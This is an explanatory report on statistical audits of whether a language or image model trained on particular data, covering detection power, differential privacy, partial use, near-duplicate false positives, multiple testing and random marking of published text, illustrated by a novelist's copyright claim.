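When an audit finds no evidence of training, either the developer didn't use the data or the audit was too weak to detect it. Suppose an auditor compares 100 pages of Bartz's debut novel with 100 unseen pages, using a score with a single-record AUC of 0.55. Even if the model had trained on every page and the pages were independent, the p-value would fall below 0.05 only about 35% of the time, so a p-value of 0.3 would give a court almost no evidence about whether the developer used the novel.

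### The smallest effect an audit could have found

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, treat the suspect set as a mixture in which the model trained on some share of the records and not on the rest. If training raises a record's score by d standard deviations, it raises the average of the whole set by d times that share. For an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05, the expected rise has to be about 2.49 standard errors, so

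smallest detectable share = 2.49 / (d × √m)

If the auditor knows the unseen average exactly, m is the number of suspect records. With n records in each set, m is n/2. The table applies the formula to independent records.

| AUC of the single-record test | d | 100 records a side | 1,000 records a side | 10,000 records a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.07 | Cannot reliably detect full use | Cannot reliably detect full use | 50% |
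| 0.55 | 0.18 | Cannot reliably detect full use | 63% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 98% | 31% | 10% |

Halving the share of the set that was used in training quadruples the number of records needed to detect that use. At an AUC of 0.55, detecting use of a tenth of the set takes about 39,000 records on each side, compared with 390 for the whole set.

Detection is harder when records are related. At an intra-cluster correlation of 0.05, an auditor with one novel would need a single-record AUC of about 0.65 to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model trained on all of it, even with unlimited comparison books. Few tests reach that AUC on ordinary pre-training data, so a negative result for one novel is usually weak evidence that the developer left it out.

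To calculate d, the auditor also needs records known to be in the training data, which an outsider rarely has. Shihab and colleagues suggest calculating the smallest detectable share for several plausible values of d, as in the table. An auditor could also measure d on an open model with public training data, but d might be different for the disputed model.

The formula is unreliable for small samples. In three experiments, Shihab and colleagues used it to calculate how many records would give an 80% chance of detection. It gave between 8 and 42 records, but the actual detection rates were 67%, 56% and 62%. In a larger experiment, the formula underestimated the number of records needed in all nine settings that passed a check with a blind classifier, typically giving about 59% of that number. The researchers did not isolate the cause, but they suspect that the bell-curve approximation is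 inaccurate in small samples and that their permutation test was stricter than its nominal 5% level.

Simulation worked better than the formula. It repeatedly drew small samples from records of known status, ran the planned test on each sample and counted how often the test detected training. In eight of the nine settings, the resulting plans detected training between 78.5% and 92% of the time. In the ninth, no simulated plan reached 80%, so the procedure produced no plan. The formula had given a sample size of 22 records for that setting, and an audit of that size detected training 1% of the time.

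An auditor could report a negative result like this: "We found no evidence of training. With 1,000 independent passages on each side and a score whose AUC on a comparable model was 0.55, the audit had an 80% chance of detecting use of at least 63% of the passages. It could easily have missed use of a smaller share." The report should also give the significance level and the results of the checks on the comparison set.

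### What weakens the signal

A mismatched comparison set can hide training as well as falsely suggest it. With an AUC of 0.55 and 1,000 records on each side, the chance of detecting full use falls from 99% to 54% if the comparison pages are 0.1 standard deviations easier to predict than the suspect pages. Synthetic comparison text can also hide training. In tests by Zarzecki and colleagues, it differed so much from the real text that adding the model's membership scores barely improved the classifier.

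The signal also weakens as more people contribute to the training data, because each person's share shrinks. In Song and Shmatikov's audit of word rankings, precision, recall and AUC were all at least 0.95 with up to 1,000 Reddit users in the training data. With 4,000 users, the AUC was still about 0.9 but precision fell below 0.8, and performance dropped further with 10,000. Song and Shmatikov expected the audit to fail on models trained on data from dozens or hundreds of thousands of people, and noted that some commercial text generators use data from millions.

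Ordinary data cleaning can have the same effect. In the CC News dataset that Kandpal and colleagues used, 11% of the articles had an exact duplicate from the same website. Removing the duplicates before fine-tuning lowered the AUC of their user-inference test from 0.657 to 0.591. They also tried limiting how many documents each source contributed, using *canary* users, which are real sources with the same short phrase added to every document. The AUC fell from 0.77 with 100 documents per canary to near chance with five. A source without the added phrase that contributed five articles would probably be at least as hard to detect.

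Stopping training early gave little protection. On CC News, the test reached 95% of its final AUC after only 5% of the fine-tuning. When the data appears during training can matter more. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, traces of documents seen early in training faded.

The training data may also contain the material in a different form from the one the auditor tests. Shihab and colleagues further trained a small Pythia model on data that included four copies of each of 200 reading-comprehension questions. They compared it with a matched model trained the same way without the questions, and repeated this with five random seeds. The difference between these questions and held-out ones grew by about 1.01 standard deviations when the training data included the exact questions and answers, but showed no measurable change (−0.01) when it included only the answers. An audit of the full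 questions would therefore have missed training on the answers alone, which could still matter to someone whose benchmark had leaked.

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, found that rewording text before training can remove much of the signal that membership tests rely on.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one part of the training data can affect the result. Developers usually achieve it by capping the influence of each record or person on an update and adding random noise. Consider two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra unit of data. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

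P(training on one dataset gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on the other gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Since S can be the set of all models that an audit would flag, the definition also limits the audit:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With an ε of 2 and a negligible δ, an audit with a false positive rate of 1% can detect use at most 7.4% of the time, whatever score it uses.

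The protected unit can be a single record or everything one person contributed, and this choice determines whether the limit applies to a group audit. Song and Shmatikov tested a word-prediction model with person-level protection, trained on data from 5,000 Reddit users with an ε of 4.129. At that ε, an audit could in principle detect up to 62% of contributors at a false positive rate of 1%, but theirs did no better than guessing. The model ranked words about equally high in training text and unseen text, and it rarely predicted uncommon words, which had been the audit's best evidence. It also predicted only 15% of words correctly, compared with 20% for an ordinary model trained on only 100 users.

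Record-level protection is much weaker for a person with many records. If someone contributed k records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), and the allowance δ grows too. With an ε of 2, the factor for someone with five emails is about 22,000, which places no useful limit on an audit, and the median sender in the Enron dataset has 279 emails.

Kandpal and colleagues measured what record-level protection does in practice by fine-tuning a model on the Enron emails with three values of ε.

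| Training | Loss on held-back emails | AUC for senders | Senders detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.43 | 0.881 | 27.9% |
| ε = 32 | 2.67 | 0.679 | 10.3% |
| ε = 8 | 2.71 | 0.667 | 10.3% |
| ε = 2 | 2.77 | 0.647 | 11.8% |

Protecting individual emails made senders harder to detect but didn't hide them completely. The AUC fell almost as far with an ε of 32 as with an ε of 2, although 32 is too high to guarantee anything useful even for a single email, so the noise and the poorer fit probably explain most of the drop. Ordinary training took no more than a third of one pass over the data to reach a lower loss than any of the protected models.

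If a developer argues that differential privacy rules out the use an auditor claims to have detected, the auditor should ask for ε, δ and the unit of protection. For a claim about an author's books, a small ε would be relevant if it applied to whole authors, but not if it applied only to individual passages.

### When the developer used only part of the data

A developer may train on only part of a dataset, for example by taking a random sample, filtering out low-quality records or collecting only the pages that a crawler reached. Many audits are designed to distinguish full use from no use, and their results can be unpredictable when use is partial. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?*, tested the original version of dataset inference and a method that plants marks in the data. Both were always correct when the model had trained on all or none of a dataset.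 With partial use, a method might report training when the developer had used 50% of the data but not when it had used 60%.

The threshold is one source of these errors. Song and Shmatikov trained models on only part of each user's text, then queried them with all of it. On translation and film dialogue, recall fell sharply as the unused portion grew, and for translation it was close to zero when half the text was unused. The AUC stayed high, so contributors still tended to score above other people, but most fell below the threshold, which the auditor had set using shadow models trained on all of their contributors' text. Training some shadow models on only part of each contributor's text would give a more suitable threshold.

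Zhou and colleagues tested whether their audit of chatbot answers could detect partial use of a dataset. The audit had correctly identified every model trained on a full dataset. For each of four datasets, they fine-tuned ten models on a random 75% of the data, and the audit missed one of the ten models for two of the datasets. When they used 50%, it missed models for all four datasets, including three of the ten for two of them.

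Their audit decides by majority, and questions from the unused part of the data will usually count as evidence against training. It should therefore be unreliable when the developer used about half the data. It still detected most models trained this way, probably because training on one half also changed the answers to similar questions in the other.

Zhou and colleagues argue that dataset inference is the wrong tool for small subsets, because it would be odd to conclude that a developer had used a dataset if it used only one record out of thousands. That is reasonable for one record, but a publisher would still want to know if a developer had used half its catalogue. Estimating the share of records used avoids having to decide how much counts as using the dataset.

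### Estimating the share from average scores

*Usage inference* estimates what proportion of a dataset a model trained on. If the used records score like known members and the rest like unseen records, the average for the whole suspect set is

observed mean = share × member mean + (1 − share) × unseen mean

Solving for the share gives

share = (observed mean − unseen mean) / (member mean − unseen mean)

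Suppose the suspect records average 0.524, unseen records 0.50 and known members 0.56. The estimate is 0.024 / 0.06 = 40%.

With 1,000 suspect records and a standard deviation of 0.25, the observed mean has a standard error of 0.25 / √1,000 = 0.0079. Dividing this by 0.06 gives a standard error of about 13 percentage points for the share, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 66%. The audit is good evidence that the developer used some of the records, but a poor estimate of how many. If the auditor also estimates the member and unseen means from 1,000 records each, the interval widens to between 8% and 72%. Narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 6,700 suspect records, even if the other two means were known exactly.

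The interval also doesn't account for errors in choosing the comparison records. In this example, a mismatch of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.025, which would produce an estimate of 42% for a developer who had used none of the data. The known members also have to be representative. If the auditor chose passages that the model can reproduce word for word, their average might be 0.62 instead of 0.56, and the estimated share would fall from 40% to 20%. The formula can also overestimate the share if training on some of a novelist's pages makes her other pages more predictable.

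*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula when known members are available and proposes another estimate when the auditor has only unseen records. The auditor gives each suspect record a p-value based on its rank among the unseen records. About 10% of records the model did not train on should have p-values above 0.9, while members should seldom score that high. If the model had trained on none of 1,000 suspect records, about 100 would have p-values above 0.9. Finding only 70 suggests that about 70% of the records are unseen and 30% are members.

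With a weak score, this simple count greatly underestimates use. At an AUC of 0.55, about 7% of members also have p-values above 0.9, so the estimated share of records used would be roughly 30% even if the developer had used them all. Liu and colleagues reduce the bias by estimating the density of p-values at 1, where members should be rarest.

They use the estimated share to identify more individual members while limiting the proportion of false accusations. On WikiMIA, with a limit of 10%, this raised the proportion of members identified from one model's scores from 0.5–1.7% to 1.7–5.9%, depending on the score. Detection rates could be lower on text without that benchmark's mismatch in dates.

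An auditor who wants a firmer claim can calculate a lower limit on the share instead of an estimate. Shihab and colleagues derived one that doesn't require the scores to follow any particular distribution. The limit was too low to be useful in their experiments, staying at zero in every test with 512 records. They calculated that certifying a share of 10% to 20% would take about 3,500 to 79,000 records in each group.

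### Correcting a count of flagged records

Tong and colleagues start from a single-record test that flags each record as used or unused. The proportion flagged is a poor estimate of the share because the test makes errors in both directions, so they correct it:

share = (proportion flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If the test flags 60% of members, 40% of unseen records, and 48% of the suspect set, the estimated share of the suspect set used in training is (0.48 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 40%. This is the earlier formula with each score replaced by 0 or 1.

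To measure the two error rates, the auditor trains at least one reference model on a random half of the disputed dataset. This requires knowing how the developer trained its model. Tong and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers in six combinations of network and dataset. The disputed set had 500 images, and the share the developer had trained on ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. For each combination, they calculated the average error at each share and reported the largest average. The table shows the range of these figures across the six combinations, in percentage points.

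| Reference models | Proportion flagged, uncorrected | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 48 | 5 to 18 |
| 8 | 8 to 39 | 2 to 11 |
| 42 | 4 to 29 | 1 to 7 |

The correction helped in every combination. The paper's summary gives a maximum error below 10 points with even one reference model. But for one network on CIFAR-10, the error was 18 points with one model and still 11 with eight. The 95% confidence intervals were typically about 10 points wide and contained the true share more than 90% of the time. They are much narrower than the interval in the worked example because single-record tests are more accurate on these small image classifiers than on most language models.

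The calculation assumes that the developer was no more likely to use easily detected records than others. Suppose half the records are easy, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and the rest are hard, with rates of 60% and 40%. The overall rates are then 75% and 25%. If the developer used all the easy records and none of the hard ones, the test flags 90% of the easy records and 40% of the hard ones, or 65% overall. The formula gives (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 80%, although the true share is 50%. Applying the formula to each group separately gives 100% for the easy records and 0% for the hard ones, which average to the correct 50%.

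Tong and colleagues therefore divide records into groups that are about equally easy to detect and correct each group separately. To test this, they had the developer favour either the most or the least informative images. The largest average error was 11 points in both cases, up from 6 points under random selection. The best method based on modelling the outputs at every possible share had errors above 60 points when the auditor didn't know how the developer chose its images.

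They also tried the method on books. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on varying proportions of 50 books first published in 2023, taking continuous stretches of text instead of random passages.

| Proportion of the text used | Average error, uncorrected | Average error, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34 points | 17 points |
| 20% | 24 points | 16 points |
| 40% | 12 points | 8 points |
| 60% | 4 points | 3 points |
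| 80% | 13 points | 5 points |
| 100% | 24 points | 6 points |

The estimates were least accurate when the developer had used little or none of the data, which is also when an error could do the most harm. An estimate of 15% or 20% from this audit would be poor evidence that the developer had used any of the books. The confidence intervals are also calculated as if records were independent. Tong and colleagues found this to be roughly true of their images, but it is doubtful for neighbouring passages of a novel.

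A single estimate of 40% for all of Bartz's novels could also mean either that a developer used two of five equally long novels in full or that it used 40% of the pages in each. The difference is important for Bartz, and an auditor could estimate the share for each novel separately, but the intervals would be wider.

### Estimating the share without reference models or unseen data

In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) audit image generators without training a reference model. They redraw each suspect image with another image generator and treat the results as images the audited model was not trained on. They also compress and reconstruct the original images with the same software, so that both sets contain similar artefacts. They then calculate several membership scores for each image and use standard statistical methods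 to estimate what proportion of the originals were in the training data.

The generator that redraws the images has to be of a different type from the disputed model. An image redrawn by a similar model tends to have an unusually low loss under the disputed model, so it looks like a training image even though it is new. In tests, using a generator of the same type made the estimates much less accurate.

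With 1,000 suspect images, the average error was 6 to 13 percentage points for four models that generate images piece by piece, depending on the model and the statistical method. With only 100, it was 10 to 23 points. For a diffusion model, the average error with 1,000 images was 22 to 28 points, and one method was wrong by as much as 52 points at one of the tested shares. Replacing the redrawn images with real unseen ones reduced the diffusion model's average error to between 7 and 10 points, so the redrawn images caused most of the error.

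Łapacz and colleagues say the reconstruction step removes most of the bias from the redrawn images, but the average errors they report give little support for this. For the four piece-by-piece models, the step lowered the error in only 4 of 16 combinations of model and statistical method, and most of the changes were small. For the diffusion model, it raised the average error with every method.

The saving in computation is much clearer. An audit of a model with 1.5 billion parameters took about 43 minutes on one graphics processor, while training a single reference model would take an estimated 1,500 hours.

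Łapacz and colleagues did not test the case where the developer had used none of the images. They leave that question to dataset inference, but its usual versions need the unseen images that their method is meant to replace. They also found that, before the reconstruction step was applied, redrawn images led to overestimates when the true share was small. An auditor with no unseen images should therefore not treat a low estimate from this method as evidence that the developer used any of the data.

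## Reading a positive result

Suppose an audit of Bartz's debut gives a p-value of 0.001. If the comparison pages match the novel and the developer didn't train on it, chance would produce a result this strong once in a thousand audits. A judge would still ask how often the whole procedure, with its imperfect comparison pages, gives a positive result for a developer who never used the book. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no outsider can calculate that rate for a commercial model, and that a membership test therefore can't prove training.

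### The argument that proof is impossible

Zhang and colleagues first define what it means for a developer not to have used the data. Imagine that the developer has collected a training set D, which includes the disputed data x, and then flips a fair coin. On heads, the developer deletes x and trains on the rest. This is the null hypothesis. On tails, the developer trains on all of D. The error rate that matters is

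false positive rate = share of the models trained on D without x that the test would flag

Training without x can produce many slightly different models, even on the same data, because the starting weights and the order of the records vary randomly between runs. Researchers in a laboratory can train a few hundred models without x and count how many the test flags. An outsider doesn't know what else is in D or exactly how the developer trained the model, and could rarely afford even one more run.

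Auditors therefore substitute the rate at which the test flags other records that their one model was never trained on. This is an error rate across records, whereas the definition above uses an error rate across models.

A test's estimated false positive rate can be far from its true rate for a particular record x, as Zhang and colleagues show with an invented "bad" model. Suppose a model trained without x has a loss on x of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and a loss of 1 on every other unseen record. A test that reports training whenever the loss is below 0.5 never flags the other records, so its estimated false positive rate is zero, but its true rate for x is 50%. Real models show a milder version of this. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that the verdict on a single training record can easily flip with the random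 seed that sets the order of the data.

One solution is to choose the data at random. Suppose the owner draws x from N equally suitable candidates before publishing it, and the developer's model doesn't depend on which one the owner drew. If the developer left x out, the chance that x is among the k candidates with the lowest loss is at most k/N. With 1,000 candidates, the p-value is 0.001 if x has the lowest loss. This holds even if the model behaves oddly on one candidate, because the owner is unlikely to have drawn that one. The permutation test for exchangeable records relies on the same reasoning.

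Even if x was drawn at random, the test can give a false positive when publishing x changes what other people write. In Zhang and colleagues' example, J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list, so the hero could just as easily have been called Leo Osborne. A developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data, but the model still trains on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. It therefore predicts the published text better than a copy in which the hero is Leo Osborne, and the test gives a positive result even though the developer left the books out. A fair comparison would require changing the name across the whole web and training the model again.

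Zhang and colleagues object to using unpublished drafts as comparison data, and to comparing records from just before and just after a cutoff date. A developer with a February 2023 cutoff may have last copied a particular site in 2022. The site's February pages would then not be in the training data, and the audit would miss the use of older pages. Official cutoff dates can also be wrong, so the model may have been trained on the later records.

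### How far the argument applies to groups

Zhang and colleagues allow x to be a whole collection, so their argument also applies to group audits. Pooling documents does, however, reduce the risk that a model predicts the data unusually well by chance. Banaei and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in the order of the training data. On documents that neither run had trained on, the difference averaged 0.0001 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. If these chance differences are independent, their average over 100 documents has a standard deviation of 0.00075, about a thirtieth of the effect of one exposure. The pages of one novel are not independent, because a model that happens to suit the novelist's style could predict all of them unusually well. Still, chance differences between training runs seem a much smaller threat to a group audit than to a test of one record.

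Publication can create a false signal that doesn't average out when an auditor tests more pages. Suppose that training on other text about a novel lowers a model's loss on a character's surname from 3 nats to 0.1, and that the surname appears once every 300 tokens. The average loss then falls by about 0.0097 nats per token, over two fifths of the 0.0221 that Banaei and colleagues measured for one exposure. Since the character appears throughout the book, testing more pages makes the false signal clearer. An auditor could leave out names, invented terms and famous lines, and score only passages that don't appear elsewhere online. This would weaken the effect, but nobody could say exactly how much of it remained.

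The objection is much weaker when nobody has discussed or copied the data. Websites don't generally reproduce a hospital's scans or a company's internal emails, so leaving them out of a training set changes little else in it. Most novels are somewhere in between, with a few reviews and perhaps some quotations on readers' websites.

Random assignment can deal with much of the rest. Suppose a hospital gave a contractor the scans of a randomly chosen half of its patients and kept the other half private. If the hospital later suspects that a model trained on the shared scans, it can compare the two halves and get a valid p-value by randomly reassigning patients between them, keeping each patient's scans together. It doesn't need to train another model. Banaei and colleagues also assigned documents at random in their experiment. At the last checkpoint before insertion, the average difference between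 the chosen documents and their partners was within 0.0011 nats per token of zero. It rose only after the model had trained on the chosen documents. Few claimants will have divided their data at random before a dispute, but they can add random marks to future publications.

Defenders of dataset inference have mostly responded by improving the comparison data. Zhao and colleagues use synthetic endings, which address the mismatch between the two sets of text but not the effects of publication. If readers' websites quote a novel's real sentences, a model trained on those sites can predict the real sentences better than the synthetic ones without having trained on the book.

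Banaei and colleagues think a few dozen documents can support a claim about a whole collection well, if the comparison documents match them and the reference model is similar to the disputed one. Zarzecki and colleagues regard open records of the training data as the most reliable basis for a claim, and statistical audits as supporting evidence.

Zhang and colleagues are right that an audit with comparison data chosen afterwards has no guaranteed false positive rate, but that doesn't mean the rate is high. A positive result would be more credible if the audit produced few false positives on many models known not to have trained on the data, although these tests would not give a precise error rate for the disputed model.

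### Similar data from other people

A model may also have trained on data that resembles the claimant's. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, by Shahbaz Rezaei and Xin Liu, describes how a developer could use this in court. The auditor gives the judge a list of flagged images and evidence that the test is rarely wrong. The developer then searches a public collection for unseen images that its model represents in nearly the same way as the flagged ones, and asks the judge to run the test on those.

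LiRA's false positive rate on a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.034% on ordinary images to about 1.1% on these lookalikes. Another test's rate rose from 0.003% to roughly 5%. This is probably because a classifier's last layer works from an internal summary of the image, so two images with nearly identical summaries get nearly identical outputs and therefore similar membership scores.

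Rezaei and Liu compare this with DNA evidence. Some genetic variants are more common in certain ethnic groups, so forensic scientists consider the relevant population when they calculate the chance of a random match. An auditor should likewise measure the false positive rate on records that resemble the flagged ones. For Bartz's debut, that means recent novels in the same genre. A low false positive rate on Victorian fiction would be little evidence that the test is reliable for such novels.

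Szyller and colleagues tested whether dataset inference would wrongly flag a model as stolen when a company had trained it independently on the same kind of data. They randomly split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into two halves, one for the owner and one for an independent company. Using Blind Walk and ten of the owner's images, the test wrongly flagged the independent company's model as stolen, with a typical p-value of about 10⁻⁸. On CIFAR-100 the p-value was about 0.01. Using up to 100 of the owner's images made the false positive look even stronger.

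The original experiments did not reveal this problem because of their choice of control. The independent model that Blind Walk correctly cleared had been trained on the same public images used as the comparison set. Training on those images would have raised their scores, making it harder for the owner's images to score higher.

Szyller and colleagues explain the false accusation by pointing out that models trained on the same distribution have similar prediction margins. That explains why the independent company's model resembles the owner's, but not why it treated the owner's images differently from the public ones, since it had trained on neither. Perhaps the two sets of CIFAR-10 images differ slightly, or the network that scores the images had learned to recognise particular ones. Training that network on more data or making it larger did not solve the problem. An auditor should therefore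 include models trained on a competitor's similar data among the controls.

Such overlaps can easily arise in practice. Szyller and colleagues give the example of two companies that buy synthetic financial data from the same vendor. An audit might wrongly indicate that one company used the other's dataset, although a finding that both had trained on the vendor's data would be correct.

Related data can also distort the estimated size of an effect. Banaei and colleagues would have overestimated the effect of training on a document by a factor of about two if they had not used held-back partners for comparison.

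### Near-duplicates of the same record

News agencies distribute the same story to many sites, and each site may edit it slightly. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model trains on one version and an auditor tests for another. Their experiment has four conditions, because the exact article can be in or out of the training data, and so can its near-duplicates. A standard test does not account for the two conditions in which the near-duplicates are in the training data. The auditor sets the threshold using articles with no near-duplicates there, then takes any higher score as a sign that the model trained on the exact article.

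Researchers found 200 news articles with natural near-duplicates and fine-tuned 128 copies of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. LiRA, set to a false positive rate of 1%, flagged 99.7% of the articles that were absent from the training data but had near-duplicates in it. Its error rate on articles without near-duplicates was about 1% to 2%. In a similar experiment with Wikipedia text and GPT-2, near-duplicates raised the false positive rate from 1.4% to 81%.

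An auditor could raise the threshold to allow for near-duplicates. The table shows the effect on a simpler test that uses the loss and one threshold for all the news articles, with a target false positive rate of 5%.

| Exact article in training data | Near-duplicates in training data | Flagged with the standard threshold | Flagged with the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% | at most 5% |
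| Yes | No | 34% | 0% |
| No | Yes | 88% | 5% |
| Yes | Yes | 99% | 17% |

The higher threshold prevents most of the false accusations, but it also makes the test miss nearly all the articles the model trained on. Including near-duplicates in the reference models' training data works better if the auditor can find enough of them. The false positive rate was 70% with one of eight versions included, 19% with two and 6% with four.

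Removing duplicates from the training data before fine-tuning did not solve the problem, because versions that differed enough to escape the filter still caused false positive rates above 90%. Shared wording seems to matter more than shared meaning. When the researchers replaced the near-duplicates with paraphrases that shared almost no phrases with the original, the false positive rate was 10%, twice the target. These figures all come from fine-tuned models, so they are probably too high for text in a large model's main training data.

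Zhang and colleagues' coin flip avoids this error because deleting x from the training set leaves its near-duplicates in place. But an auditor who trains reference models on unrelated text is testing a different null hypothesis, in which the near-duplicates are missing too. The problem would therefore remain no matter how many of these models the auditor trained.

When auditors can't rule out near-duplicates of a record, Liu and colleagues recommend reporting only whether the model trained on some version of it, not whether it trained on that exact record. On the news articles, the test for near-duplicates had an AUC of 0.98, but identifying the exact article when its near-duplicates were also in the training data had an AUC of 0.75. The corresponding AUC for image classification was only 0.52, because the classifier had learned from near-duplicates almost everything it could learn from the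 exact image.

### When a group claim survives

Whether related data makes a positive result wrong depends on the claim.

| Claim | If the model trained on other copies or edited versions | If the model trained on similar data from other people |
|---|---|---|
| The developer took these files from our archive | A positive result may be wrong | A positive result may be wrong |
| The developer trained on this author's writing | A positive result is right | A positive result may be wrong |
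| The developer trained on material of this kind | A positive result is right | A positive result is right |

Near-duplicates do little harm to a novelist's audit. A developer that trained on a reprint or a pirated copy with a few scanning errors still trained on her writing. Ertan and colleagues point out that copyright concerns protected expression and not exact duplication, so a lightly edited copy can matter as much as the original. But a summary or review of the book is a different work, and a positive result caused by one would be wrong.

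A newspaper has more to lose. Suppose a developer used none of its 1,000 articles, but did train on other sites' versions of 200 agency stories that the newspaper also published. With the error rates from the LiRA experiment, a test set to a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 207 articles instead of 10:

800 × 1% + 200 × 99.7% ≈ 207

Pooling the scores would make text that the newspaper shares with other sources look like overwhelming evidence that the developer had copied from the newspaper. The auditor could prevent much of this error by removing agency stories, press releases and quoted documents before the audit. If the claim is that the developer copied articles from behind the newspaper's paywall, the auditor should also remove articles that other sites have reposted.

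An auditor can't always separate copies from other related text. Duan and colleagues describe the boundary between members and non-members as "inherently fuzzy", because so much unseen text overlaps with the training data. The training data may not even be innocent, as people can plant material in it that misleads membership tests, which Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Really is a Member?*

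### Many authors, few of them used

Suppose an authors' association tests 1,000 novelists at a false positive rate of 1%, and the developer used none of their books. The audit will accuse the developer of using about 10 of them:

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation is over 99.99%. An article about the ten novelists with the lowest p-values could look convincing even though every result in it was wrong.

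Now suppose that the developer did use some of the authors, and that the test detects 60% of them.

| Authors used, out of 1,000 | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| 50 | 30 | 9.5 | 76% |
| 500 | 300 | 5 | 98% |

The test is the same in every row, and only the share of authors whose books the developer used changes. Stronger traces of training don't remove this difficulty. Even for the papers that Banaei and colleagues inserted eight times, only 13% of the flags at a 1% false positive rate would have been correct if 0.2% of the tested papers had been in the training data.

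Other evidence about an author can therefore matter as much as the audit. At the same error rates, a positive result is 60 times as likely for an author whose books the developer used as for one whose books it didn't. If there was a 0.5% chance that the developer used an author's books, a positive result raises it to 23%. If the chance was already 50%, perhaps because the book appears in a pirated collection that the developer is known to have downloaded, the result raises it to 98%. The match that Bartz found in *The Atlantic*'s database could raise the starting chance if there is evidence that the developer used that collection.

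The association could also make its threshold stricter. Keeping the chance of any false accusation below 5% would require a p-value of 0.00005 for each author. If the p-values come from ranking, it would also require at least 19,999 unused authors.

Limiting the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accusations that are wrong, is less demanding. With a limit of 10%, the association could accuse the developer of using 30 authors' work if all 30 had p-values of 0.003 or less. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add such a limit to existing single-record tests. None of these corrections helps if the comparison set is biased, because the same bias could raise the scores of hundreds of authors.

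### Proof and grounds for an investigation

The possibility of a hidden flaw in an audit limits how strong its evidence can be, however small the p-value. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 5% chance that the audit's comparison set has a fault that would produce a positive result whatever the developer did. A developer who never used the book then has at least a 5% chance of a positive result. So even if the p-value is a trillionth, a positive result is at most 20 times as likely if the developer used the book as if it didn't, since 1 / 0.05 = 20.

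If a positive result is 20 times as likely when the model was trained on the data as when it wasn't, it would raise a 50% prior probability of training to about 95%, but a 1% prior to only 17%. Further checks for faults in the audit would strengthen the evidence, but testing more pages of the same book would only lower the p-value.

Ertan and colleagues examine membership tests as evidence in a dispute between a prosecutor, an accused developer and a judge who can't see the training data. They argue that technical evidence must be reliable to be admissible, and conclude that the tests are not enough on their own. Rezaei and Liu also advise against relying on one alone to prosecute someone, but consider it useful for deciding where to look for further evidence.

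An investigation can tolerate more false positives than a verdict, because investigators can check the result. If the association in the example narrows 1,000 authors down to 40, including 30 whose work was used, it has good reason to ask the developer about those 40. Download logs, lists of training files or the files themselves could then confirm or rule out each case. Ertan and colleagues note that in Bartz's own lawsuit against Anthropic, the court's 2025 ruling on training relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

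## Marking data before publication

A data owner can get a guaranteed false positive rate for a later audit by marking the data before publishing it. The owner draws the mark at random from a set of equally suitable marks and keeps the unused ones secret, so that they can later serve as the comparison set. An audit has no such guarantee when the auditor chooses comparison data only after a dispute has begun.

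### The rank test

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news site gives each article a random nine-digit number. The site can put the number in the page's code, where web crawlers collect it but readers don't see it. To test whether a model trained on the article, an auditor calculates the model's loss on the published number and on 999 others drawn at random, then ranks all 1,000 from lowest to highest loss. If the published number ranks third, the p-value is at most 0.003.

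This is the limit for randomly chosen data from the previous section, which Zhang and colleagues prove as their Lemma 1. If the owner draws one of N marks with equal probability, the model never trained on the published mark, and nothing in its training depended on the draw, then

P(the published mark ranks k-th or better) ≤ k/N

The proof has three steps:

1. Take any fixed model. Its losses put the N marks in a fixed order, with at most k marks in the first k places.
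2. The owner's draw had nothing to do with the model, so each mark has a chance of 1/N of being the published one. The chance that the published mark is in the first k places is therefore at most k × 1/N.
3. Training is partly random, so the developer could have ended up with many different models. The limit of k/N holds for each of them, so it also holds on average.

Ties have to count against the owner. If a model gives all 1,000 marks the same loss, the published mark ranks 1,000th, not first.

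The auditor doesn't need to train another model or know what else is in the training data. The limit on the false positive rate holds for any membership score, as long as the auditor chooses the score before seeing the ranks. A poor score only makes the audit more likely to miss real use.

### A coin flip for each page

An owner with many records can make a separate draw for each one. Suppose Bartz writes two versions of 50 pages in a new novel, flips a coin for each page to decide which version to publish, and keeps the others secret. If a model never trained on the book, the published version of each page has at most a 50% chance of having the lower loss. If it has the lower loss on 36 pages, the p-value is

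[C(50, 36) + C(50, 37) + … + C(50, 50)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0013

where C(50, j) is the number of ways to choose j pages out of 50.

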